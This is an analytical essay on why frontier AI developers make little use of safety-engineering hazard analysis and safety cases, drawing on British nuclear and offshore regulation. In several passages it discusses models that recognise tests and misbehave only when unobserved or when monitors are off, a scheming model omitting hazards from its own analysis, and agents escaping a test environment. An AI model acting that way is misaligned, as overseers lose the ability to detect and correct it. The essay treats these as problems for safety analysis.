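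Powerful AI within four years of January 2025 now looks more likely than it did when Greenblatt wrote, which strengthens his argument in one respect. Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's main estimate is well above that.

But Greenblatt's argument is mostly about protections that nobody has invented or built yet, and extra safety analysts wouldn't fill that gap. He also sets a far higher standard than the classical methods do. An FMEA that finds three ways for a monitor to fail is useful even if the total risk remains unknown. Greenblatt thought that when development would continue regardless, analysing risk was often a better aim than writing a safety case, and hazard analysis is one way to do that.

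### Developers partly choose their speed

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its main reasons, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment, the match between the model's goals and what its developers intend. No incident had forced the company to wait. In six weeks, six full-time reviewers could have completed two reviews the size of Google DeepMind's.

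Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of their training. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that an employee would probably expose it. Neither offered inside information.

Delaying also lets competitors catch up. According to the announcement, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead by delaying six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years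 of slowdown, probably with China's agreement. A delay of weeks can allow time for analysis, but not for the decade of research that some people think is necessary.

Developers can often analyse hazards without delaying anything. Companies use models internally that are more capable than the ones they sell, so a model exists for some time before its release, and its training environment exists even earlier. A developer that started its safety case that early, as established industries do, would have more time than the gap between releases suggests.

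### Analysing the company instead of each model

An analysis can also cover more than one model. In its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's current policy says that a developer could write a single analysis for a broad category of models.

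The company's own controls may change even more slowly. In an STPA of model training, the controllers would include the research team, the monitoring software and whoever can stop a run. Analysts would ask when continuing a run, or stopping it too late, would be dangerous. They might find that an alarm goes to an employee who is asleep, or that the team that has to stop the run also has a deadline to meet, and switching to a new model would not fix either problem.

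With each release, analysts would then have to examine only what had changed. If the first analysis took four person-months and each update took one, eight releases would need 4 + 7 × 1 = 11 person-months, compared with 32 for eight full analyses.

This saves no work if the analysis depends on what a model can't do. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case pointed out that the company would be trying to create some of the abilities it had argued the model lacked, because those abilities also make a product more useful. For example, understanding its own situation makes a model more useful as an assistant but also more capable of scheming. The reviewers recommended that a safety case list the behaviours that would show it no longer holds. Analysts of a company's controls would need a similar list, since a new model may be able to break out of an environment that held the last one.

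### Letting AI do part of the work

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the July 2026 paper on a language-model tool for safety engineers, identifies cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA. Much of that cost comes from repetitive work. In the paper's tool, a model first names the losses, hazards and controllers. An ordinary program then creates a blank entry for every command under each of STPA's four questions. The model must fill each entry with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies.

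The paper's tests with models from five companies produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. If an engineer took ten minutes to check each one, the longest list would take about 30 hours, which is less than a working week, so the checking wouldn't cancel out the time saved.

The engineer still has to check the output, because tools of this kind cite safety standards that don't exist and write untestable requirements such as "the system should be safe". The paper's tool checks for these faults automatically and will not produce a report for distribution until someone fixes them or gives a written reason for overriding the check.

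Omissions are harder to catch. The program creates entries only for controllers that the model has named, so if the model leaves out the night-shift engineer, the table will still look complete. The results also depend on the choice of model. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models recovered all eight of the paper's rules for governing such tools, while a weaker pair recovered three. Even that test gives limited reassurance, because the scoring program searches for certain wording, which doesn't show whether the model has understood the hazard.

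If a frontier developer used its newest model to analyse that model's own training, a scheming model could also leave out the one hazard that mattered, and no existing tool can check a list of hazards the way a proof checker checks a proof.

Greenblatt's estimate of how much AI could help has the same difficulty. He optimistically imagined one year in which AI tripled the pace of safety work and another in which it increased the pace tenfold. That would add 2 + 9 = 11 years of work, which he roughly halved to allow for delays and other losses. But most of the gain would come from the second year's AI, and the company would need a safety case for that AI before relying on its work. For an ordinary STPA, this problem is easier to manage because an engineer can draw the control structure and let an older, better-understood model fill in the table.

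### Developers had more time in 2024

If developers made little use of hazard analysis mainly because they lacked time, they should have used it more when progress was slower. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about half the current rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Yet Mylius found no detailed account of a hazard analysis in the companies' frameworks from 2024 and 2025. This suggests that a slower pace alone wouldn't lead developers to adopt the methods. It doesn't rule out speed as a cause, because half the current rate was still very fast by the standards of aviation.

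The pace of development explains well why no developer waits for outsiders to review a full safety case before every release. It explains much less well why none has published an STPA of its training environment or monitoring, since these can stay in use from one model to the next. During Anthropic's six-week delay, two people could have spent a combined 60 working days on the small trial that Mylius proposed.

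## The view that two professions mean different things by safety

Even a developer with time to run an STPA won't do it if the people in charge of safety don't see it as their kind of work. Safety engineers and AI safety researchers both try to protect people from harm, but they often use the same words differently. Safety engineers ask whether a whole system, including the people who run it, is safe in a particular use, while many AI safety researchers ask whether a model is safe. These researchers worry most about a capable model that works against its overseers.

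### Where the vocabularies differ

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that "safety", "security", "hazard", "confidence", "risk" and "model" have different meanings in different communities. In their own field, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to it. They note that AI researchers use "safety" for a wide range of harms. The table compares typical uses, though neither field is fully consistent.

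| Word | In safety engineering | In much AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable harm when a system works in a given setting | A model's refusal of dangerous requests, or its loyalty to its developers' goals |
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm, found by studying a system with its surroundings | A dangerous subject or ability, such as help with biological weapons |
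| Risk | The likelihood of a stated harm, combined with its severity | Often a type of catastrophe, such as loss of control |
| Model | A simplified description of how something works | A trained neural network |

A safety engineer who asks for a better model of the monitoring system wants a more accurate diagram, but an AI developer may think the engineer wants a larger neural network. They can clear up this confusion quickly.

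Safety engineers themselves don't quite agree on what "hazard" means. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system, while Bloomfield and Rushby place hazards in the environment. Their example is an aircraft that pitches down without a command. For the aircraft's designers, the aircraft is the system, but for the autopilot's designers it is part of the environment, so both definitions fit the same event. Which one applies depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. AI developers who draw it around the model leave out the monitoring software, the users and the managers who decide on a release, and they will miss hazards that arise between them.

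*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "safety" has broadened. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with harm to human health, property and the environment. In AI, the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as damage to people's emotional wellbeing. Extinction is an odd example of a new kind of harm, because preventing deaths is the oldest task in safety engineering. The unfamiliar part is the cause, a machine that pursues its own goals.

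AI researchers therefore often define harm more broadly than safety engineers do, but define the system more narrowly. Fearnley and Habli expect the broader meaning of safety to make developers spell out in a safety case which harms they have considered, but they also link it to disputes over what belongs in the field. They don't say whether it is an improvement overall.

AI safety researchers also have a legitimate reason not to call their field a branch of safety engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* points out that this definition would exclude work that uses no engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to seek power.

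### Training, money and publications

The reliability engineer who wrote for MIRI came from a field that combines accident investigation, failure statistics, risk assessment and maintenance planning. People often enter AI safety by another route. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, a book about machines more intelligent than people, and follows debates about it on web forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers posted to the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues say real people follow a similar path.

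Ahmed and colleagues call the result an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members sustain it through forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, none of which requires them to investigate accidents.

Money helped this community grow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed large sums to it and to related causes through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his company went bankrupt. On the engineering side, bodies that certify or buy dangerous machines fund some of the research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored work on automated certification in which Bloomfield and Rushby took part. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that owns a company best known for inspecting ships, published a review of AI in engineered systems, *The AI Safety Paradox* by Coldicutt,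 Anyamele and colleagues (2026). These examples suggest that the two fields answer to different people, though they don't show how much money each field receives.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own research community outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its weaknesses. Yet much of their work now appears at large academic conferences. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and found that the number of AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

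Of the 2,182 safety papers from those six years, 94% relied on automated measurements such as benchmark scores. Only 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% used audits. Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned that the papers leave out harm to Black communities, which none of the abstracts named. The figures would also surprise safety engineers, who learn much of what they know from machines in use. The study covered no safety-engineering conferences, so it can't show how often AI safety researchers publish there.

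The same count is some evidence against the idea that the field is obsessed with rebellious machines. Only 28 of the papers dealt mainly with scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, compared with 761 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Fear of deception may still explain some of the interest in interpretability. *What Is AI Safety?* notes that many researchers doubt that watching a model's behaviour can ever give strong enough guarantees, so they want to look inside the model.

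*AI Safety for Everyone* reviews 383 papers and finds that the largest group deals with noisy or unusual data, a problem familiar to any reliability engineer. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*. But the search terms included words beginning with "robust", which machine-learning researchers routinely use for work on noisy data. The reviewers also excluded papers tied to one application, which probably removed much of what safety engineers write, since they usually work on one application at a time. They left out web forums too, where the debates about extinction mostly take place.

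The review also warns that talk of extinction may drive away practitioners who care about safety but don't share that fear. This is plausible, though a count of papers can't show that anybody stayed away.

### How much evidence is enough

The two professions also expect different amounts of evidence. For extreme risks, Bloomfield and Rushby want failure rates of around one in a billion per hour and a separate judgment of how much confidence that figure deserves. They say that red-teaming and random testing give "very low confidence". They think critical systems need different methods from the start, so developers can't reach the higher standard by trying harder at everyday methods.

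Safety integrity levels (SILs) illustrate the contrast. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) gives the scale for safety functions that act on demand, such as an emergency brake. At SIL 1, the function may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. At SIL 4, the most demanding level, it may fail no more than 0.01% of those times.

On this scale, Astra's failure to refuse about one harmful request in 12 would count as SIL 1, and its predecessor would not qualify. The comparison is harsh, because OpenAI's test consisted only of attacks and Astra has other safeguards for when it fails to refuse. But an AI researcher sees a large improvement from one model to the next, while a safety engineer would first ask what failure rate is acceptable for the hazard.

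### Khlaaf's charge of co-option

Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who worked on OpenAI's Codex analysis, is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She thinks the difference in vocabulary is harmful. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the respected terms of safety engineering while replacing the methods behind them.

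They criticize AI researchers for often equating "safety" with alignment. Safety engineers also have to prevent harm from a system that does exactly what its developers intend, such as the train doors that close on a timer.

"Red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers mostly use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model. That can be useful, but it does not show whether anybody at the company would notice a real attack.

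Khlaaf and West's most important example is the safety case, which engineers use to show that a system meets a limit on risk that somebody has already set. They object that an earlier Google DeepMind framework used safety cases to help set the limit. They take their view of who should set it from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept, whereas AI companies do both.

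Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI, where the borrowed safety terms could do the most harm. An official deciding whether to approve a system might read that it has a safety case and assume it meets the usual military standard.

Part of this criticism is now out of date, because Google's 2026 definition of a safety case is much closer to the classical meaning, even if the safety cases written so far have technical faults. The criticism about who decides still applies, since the companies continue to choose their own thresholds.

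The word "co-option" also suggests intent, but Khlaaf and West offer little evidence of it and allow that the weakening of safety principles may be inadvertent. The gradual spread of meaning that Fearnley and Habli describe could have produced the same result without anyone planning it. However, an official misled by the term "safety case" would be no better off if the change in meaning was unintended.

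### The alignment researchers' reply

According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity as "fear-mongering" in *Nature* in September 2026, and expressed much more concern about unreliable AI in life-or-death settings. The institute also reports that Boyan Milanov, Khlaaf's colleague there, told *Politico* that alignment will "never be reliable enough to replace proper safety".

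Alignment researchers reply that engineers' idea of safety assumes a kind of failure that may not be the one to worry about with AI. Engineers developed much of their toolkit for parts that wear out or break by chance, but a capable AI might adapt to whatever people do to check it. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*.

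Classical safety engineering can use records of past failures to estimate when similar parts will fail. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, a companion essay to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes an investigation into an aircraft engine whose fan blade snapped after 32,636 cycles of use. Investigators could compare it with 15 other blades that had cracked after an average of about 33,000 cycles. An airline can use such figures to schedule inspections of its other engines. This works because a blade cracks at the same rate whether or not an inspection is due.

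If a model would misbehave on 1% of real opportunities, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, testers would see misbehaviour in 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of their trials, or one in 2,000. They would underestimate the true rate by a factor of 20. More tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Timing causes a similar problem. If a monitor is off 1% of the time, it will miss about 1% of faults that occur at random. But a model that can tell when the monitor is off could misbehave only then, and the monitor would miss all of it.

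Engineers also improve safety by studying accidents, which is partly how American aviation got down to about one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours. The essay predicts that a superintelligent AI that turned against people would leave nobody alive to investigate. It says AI companies lack the rigour of air traffic controllers, but argues that no amount of rigour would make it safe to build such a system with today's techniques.

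This reply is strong against estimated failure rates and any argument that safeguards fail independently, but much weaker against STPA, whose analysts don't assume that failures are random. They can list "the model gives the monitor a false account of its work" alongside "the sensor is dirty" and look for a control for each.

The reply also leaves out security engineers, who have always faced opponents that study their defences. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) makes the usual distinction that safety means preventing harm in general, while security implies an adversary. A scheming model is a problem for both fields, because the adversary is part of the system itself. Banks have a similar problem with dishonest employees, so they require two people to approve a large payment.

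Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing from nuclear security the "design basis threat", which is the worst attack that a system's designers must plan for. This could work for current models, whose abilities people can at least partly measure. But nobody knows how to set that limit for a model much more capable than the analysts, and in that case the alignment researchers have the stronger argument.

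The break-in at Hugging Face provides evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, which is the behaviour that alignment researchers warn about. But Khlaaf said afterwards, according to the AI Now Institute, that ordinary security engineering would have stopped them well before they reached Hugging Face's data. If that is right, developers can't excuse gaps in how they contain current AI by pointing to the strangeness of future AI.

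### Testimony from people who know both fields

The reliability engineer who wrote for MIRI combines the two outlooks. The engineer thinks that traditional risk assessment "mostly" fails for the long-term effects of AI more intelligent than people, but applies the oil industry's rule for when to stop. A well-run American refinery accepts, very roughly, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any single source of risk will kill one person. The engineer uses a 5–10% estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, taken from a 2023 survey of AI experts, and concludes that a mature industry would halt at once.

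The engineer admits that 1 in 10,000 is a yearly risk from one source, while 5% is the total risk from a whole field. Still, 5% is 500 times as high, and it applies to everyone alive instead of one worker. So someone who doubts the classical methods of estimating risk can still hold AI companies to the classical standard for how much risk is acceptable.

A practising safety engineer who works on autonomous machines reported in 2026 that AI organisations had always shown "serious scepticism" in talks that system safety had more to offer than the usual techniques of computer science. The engineer has also seen machines exploit gaps in their written requirements, and regards this as the problem AI researchers call specification gaming, where a system follows the letter of an instruction but not its purpose.

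This engineer blames both professions. Many safety engineers assume their methods will carry over to AI unchanged, and many refuse to accept that AI poses a serious risk. Some AI safety researchers rightly reject the first assumption, but then dismiss everything else safety engineers know.

Neither account is strong evidence on its own. The safety engineer doesn't name the organisations or say how many there were, so there may be no frontier developer among them. Engineers who found AI companies welcoming would also have less reason to write about a divide.

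AI experts also disagree among themselves about what kind of thing AI is, so this disagreement isn't simply one between the two professions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, many didn't know specific ideas from AI safety.

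### Whether culture is a cause or an effect

A professional culture can sustain itself. *What Is AI Safety?* argues that the boundaries of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments treat as experts. Managers find it easier to judge candidates whose work resembles their own, so a team of machine-learning researchers may hire more machine-learning researchers, who help choose the next hires. A few founders could therefore shape a large field without deciding to keep safety engineers out.

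But funding helped shape this culture. Donors paid for much of the early community, and they could have paid for hazard analysts instead. Companies can also adopt another profession's habits when they see a reason to, as AI developers did with information security. Teams probably think first of the methods familiar from their own culture, and whether they have to learn others depends on their incentives.

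A developer could test this by giving a group of experienced safety engineers real authority over its releases. If culture is the main obstacle, hazard analysis should soon become routine there without any change in law or the market. If incentives matter more, the developer would probably set the engineers' analyses aside whenever a launch was due. OpenAI has run a very small version of this experiment. It published Khlaaf's Codex analysis in 2022, but its 2026 framework names no method of hazard analysis. One engineer's work did not become routine at the company, perhaps because colleagues never saw the point of it or because nothing required them to continue it.

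## The view that neither law nor competition rewards assurance

No law required OpenAI to write the hazard analysis of Codex that it published in 2022, or to do the same for later models. By contrast, a British company that wanted to run a nuclear power station or a North Sea oil platform first had to convince a regulator that it could do so safely.

Assurance costs money and can delay a launch, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. If no authority stops developers that skip it, they avoid the expense and possible delay that a more careful competitor takes on.

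### How safety cases became compulsory in Britain

A 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, led to Britain's first nuclear licensing law and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which brought the rules together, only the state's own Atomic Energy Authority, which had been running Windscale, could run a reactor without a licence. The minister could attach any safety conditions that seemed necessary and revoke the licence at any time. Anyone who ran a reactor without a licence, or broke a condition, faced up to five years in prison. The operator also had to compensate people for injury or damage from its nuclear material, even if it had not been careless.

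*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the British safety case to this Act. The Act's licensing sections don't use the term, because the duty comes from the conditions attached to each licence. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that one standard condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also lists a condition on reviewing safety cases periodically. When Britain's electricity board wanted to build an American type of reactor in the 1980s, a public inquiry examined the plan for almost two years, working largely from the safety case.

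The offshore industry adopted safety cases much later. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases, and *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* came into force in May 1993. Companies had to write a safety case for each installation, showing that they had an adequate system for managing safety and had reduced the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable.

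The Health and Safety Executive, a government regulator, assessed every safety case. Existing installations could keep operating without an accepted one until 30 November 1995. After that, operating without one was a crime, and so was departing from one that the regulator had accepted, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Companies therefore wrote their own safety rules, which became legally binding once the regulator accepted them.

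By March 1995 the regulator had sent companies 588 formal notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance of their safety cases, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). About 40% of the notes in a limited sample concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in British waters.

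Chemical plants on land had been under a similar duty since 1984, while the offshore industry remained, in Wilkinson's word, "insulated" from the idea. Some oil companies ran both onshore sites and offshore platforms, so they must have known about the method years before the law made them use it offshore. This is good evidence that knowing about a method isn't enough to make companies use it.

But the law was only one of the pressures on the companies. Of 21 companies that researchers surveyed for the regulator, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others mainly credited Cullen's report. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992), then head of the regulator's offshore division, wrote that it often takes a major accident to draw attention to weak rules.

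The companies' first responses to Piper Alpha were mostly technical, such as new valves and changes in platform design. Many managers thought the later changes in attitudes and procedures mattered more. OpenAI's first response to the break-in at Hugging Face was similarly technical. The company has since called for safety documentation, but this documentation does not need a regulator's acceptance.

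### What the law requires of frontier developers

Governments have started to regulate frontier AI, mostly by making companies publish the kind of framework they had already begun to write voluntarily. Anthropic names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice as examples.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents and, as GovAI notes, send the state quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million. The RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law requires a safety case, a particular method of hazard analysis, or official approval before a model is released.

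The EU's rules come closer to the classical approach. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to identify risks through a structured process. For each model, they give the AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. They must often bring in outside evaluators as well. They don't need the AI Office's approval before release, though the European Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

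| Rules | Hazard analysis | Argument that the risk is acceptable | Official approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear licence | Needed for the safety case | Safety case | Needed to operate |
| British offshore regulations | Needed for the safety case | Safety case | Needed to operate |
| EU Code of Practice | Structured process, no compulsory method | Written justification for each model | Not needed for release |
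| SB 53 | Developer describes its own approach | No safety case | Not needed for release |
| RAISE Act | Developer describes its own approach | No safety case | Not needed for release |

The Code seems to have influenced what companies write. OpenAI's 2026 framework has similar wording on finding risks and on what would undermine its justification. But OpenAI could adopt this wording without naming a method such as STPA, so the Code has so far brought companies' vocabulary closer to safety engineering than it has brought their practice.

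Like the offshore regulations, SB 53 requires a company to obey rules it has written itself. The offshore regulator could refuse to accept a safety case that promised too little, but nobody has to accept a framework under SB 53 before it takes effect, so a company can reduce its legal risk by making vaguer promises. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

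Congress could go further, but none of the three federal proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which comes closest to a nuclear licence.
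- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

As Transformer describes them, all three depend on evaluations, which developers already prefer, and none requires hazard analysis or a safety case. Liability might still encourage both. A nuclear operator that must pay for any accident has a reason to look for hazards even when no inspector is checking, and the SAFE AI Act could give AI developers a similar reason.

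### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Anthropic hoped that its first policy, in 2023, would start a "race to the top" in which other companies copied its commitments and governments later turned them into law. Some of this happened, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic also credits the policy with pushing its own staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests.

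In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep the risks of its models acceptably low. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all took care, but anyone who takes care alone loses out.

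Suppose three companies have equal shares of the market, and each adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 3%. If one company halves its own risk, the total falls to 2.5%, and that company pays the whole cost while everyone benefits. If it instead stops work and its customers move to the other two, their risks may grow with their business to 1.5 points each. The total would then still be 3%, and the most careful company would have lost its influence. If all three halved their risks, the total would be 1.5%.

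Anthropic gives three reasons why the problem became pressing. First, its thresholds proved harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the federal government had done little. Third, some of the safeguards Anthropic might need later could be impossible for one company to provide. RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and expects that such protection would require help from national security agencies.

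The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model hadn't crossed a danger threshold, because deciding that it had would require Anthropic to pay for costly safeguards or pause. This is a good argument for changing who makes the decision, but removing the penalty instead also removes part of the reason to take the decision seriously.

Some of the new commitments depend on what competitors do, so they have little effect if every company waits for the others. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the model is safe, Anthropic will at least match them, and will delay its own work if it has to. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to adopt it, but will not necessarily delay its work.

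Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed the change for GovAI, at first disliked it. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also pointed out that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. They argued that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

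They became more positive after studying the new policy. A footnote in the old one had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcomed the new Risk Reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

The collective action problem is a reasonable explanation for not pausing alone, or for not building defences that only a government could afford, but a poor one for not doing a hazard analysis. Anthropic has promised regular Risk Reports whatever its competitors do, and the small trial of STPA that Mylius proposed would add little to the cost of those reports.

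The findings of such a trial might cost a company much more than the trial itself. If analysts showed that nobody could stop a dangerous training run in time, managers would have to delay the run or continue with the warning on record. A company under competitive pressure may therefore avoid even a cheap analysis. This would be hard to prove from outside, but Anthropic's old thresholds created the same incentive.

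*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) similarly argues that companies invest too little in preparing for failures of prevention, because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on a few. The paper proposes shared protocols and standing meetings between companies, modelled partly on nuclear safety.

Anthropic itself suggests a stronger remedy. Its policy says that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Offshore operators have worked under an arrangement much like this since the 1990s.

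### What practitioners said in 2022

The most direct evidence about incentives inside technology companies comes from 30 interviews that Rismani and colleagues held in the summer of 2022. The interviewees worked on social and ethical risks rather than on frontier safety as companies now define it. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT and a year before Anthropic's first policy, so they don't describe today's safety teams.

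Each conversation lasted about an hour. The interviewees first described their current work, then discussed FMEA and STPA for about ten minutes each. They strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure. Several said that FMEA resembled exercises they already did. They liked that STPA starts from people and losses and lists the ways a command can be unsafe. Many wanted to use the methods earlier in development, when the results could still change the design.

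The interviewees' doubts were mostly about their employers. Product teams earned recognition for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, so both saw risk work as a delay. One ethics analyst said it was hard to get product teams to fix problems "because they just want to launch the product". A researcher imagined a team replying that the work was nice but didn't count towards anyone's performance review. Interviewees at four of the companies described formal ethics reviews, but coverage was patchy where teams could choose whether to take part.

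Responsibility was also unclear. One product manager didn't know whether researchers or product managers should check that a test dataset represented users. People who found a problem often couldn't order anyone to fix it. One programme manager described teams setting their own standards without guidance and worrying about legal liability if they got them wrong.

Time was also short. One research manager had a month to create a dataset for attacking a product, which left little time to question the team's own assumptions. Some fixes could take months or years, and without clear rules on which were essential, the product team's priorities determined which fixes were made. The interviewees thought STPA would need more training and cooperation than FMEA, and wanted evidence that it worked before trying it. One product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person"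 and dramatically change their incentives.

Incentives were only part of the problem interviewees described. Some asked how either method could work for a language model with many uses, and a researcher said it was very difficult to get colleagues to write down a model of a whole system. But a company that rewarded the work could hire specialists and allow more time, so the lack of incentives probably makes the other obstacles harder to remove.

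The interviewees also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since they were the people whose advice product teams ignored. Hardly any of the 30 were engineers, and a head of product might have said that the advice was vague or came too late. Even so, the interviewees' accounts are specific, and people in different roles described similar pressures.

Rismani and colleagues also summarise a smaller study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people about using hazard analysis for machine learning. The interviewers concluded that existing tools couldn't readily support such systems, and found that teams lacked incentives, that the industry moved fast and that people underestimated the work needed to make a system robust. Eight interviews can't show how common these problems were, but the findings are consistent with those of the larger study.

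Rismani and colleagues add that when makers of medical devices and cars adopted safety engineering, regulation and the companies themselves changed along with the methods. Their interviews suggest that giving the same teams an STPA template without changing their launch targets would have achieved little.

### Paperwork without safety

A legal duty to write a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about safety. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, recalls that the aircraft's outsourced safety case "produced a large amount of paper". The safety cases for some older nuclear plants ran to thousands of documents, according to Wilkinson. Some of these safety cases came to serve the regulator better than the people who ran the plant.

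Offshore managers complained about paperwork too, although most supported the regulations. One company had to write separate safety cases for rigs of identical design. In the limited sample that the Health and Safety Executive analysed, only about 10% of its notes led to real changes in equipment or management, while the rest led to clearer explanations or extra information.

If the sample was typical, 10% of the 588 notes is still about 59 improvements, and some changes cost millions of pounds. Companies also fixed problems before the regulator saw them. While preparing a safety case, one operator found long stretches of pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes. Another company built its living quarters on a separate structure, 70 metres from the main platform.

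Figures from 13 installations suggest a large effect. Total predicted deaths in their safety cases fell by about 70%, from four a year before planned improvements to 1.19 afterwards. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and the regulator warned that other changes since Piper Alpha had probably contributed. The companies also calculated these risks themselves, and such calculations can mislead. On one gas platform, a company used a risk calculation to argue that a pipeline beside the living quarters needed no changes. Engineers disagreed, and the company eventually strengthened the blast walls and pipe supports.

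By the end of 1995, the industry had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the regulations, including repairs and new equipment, or roughly £6 million per installation.

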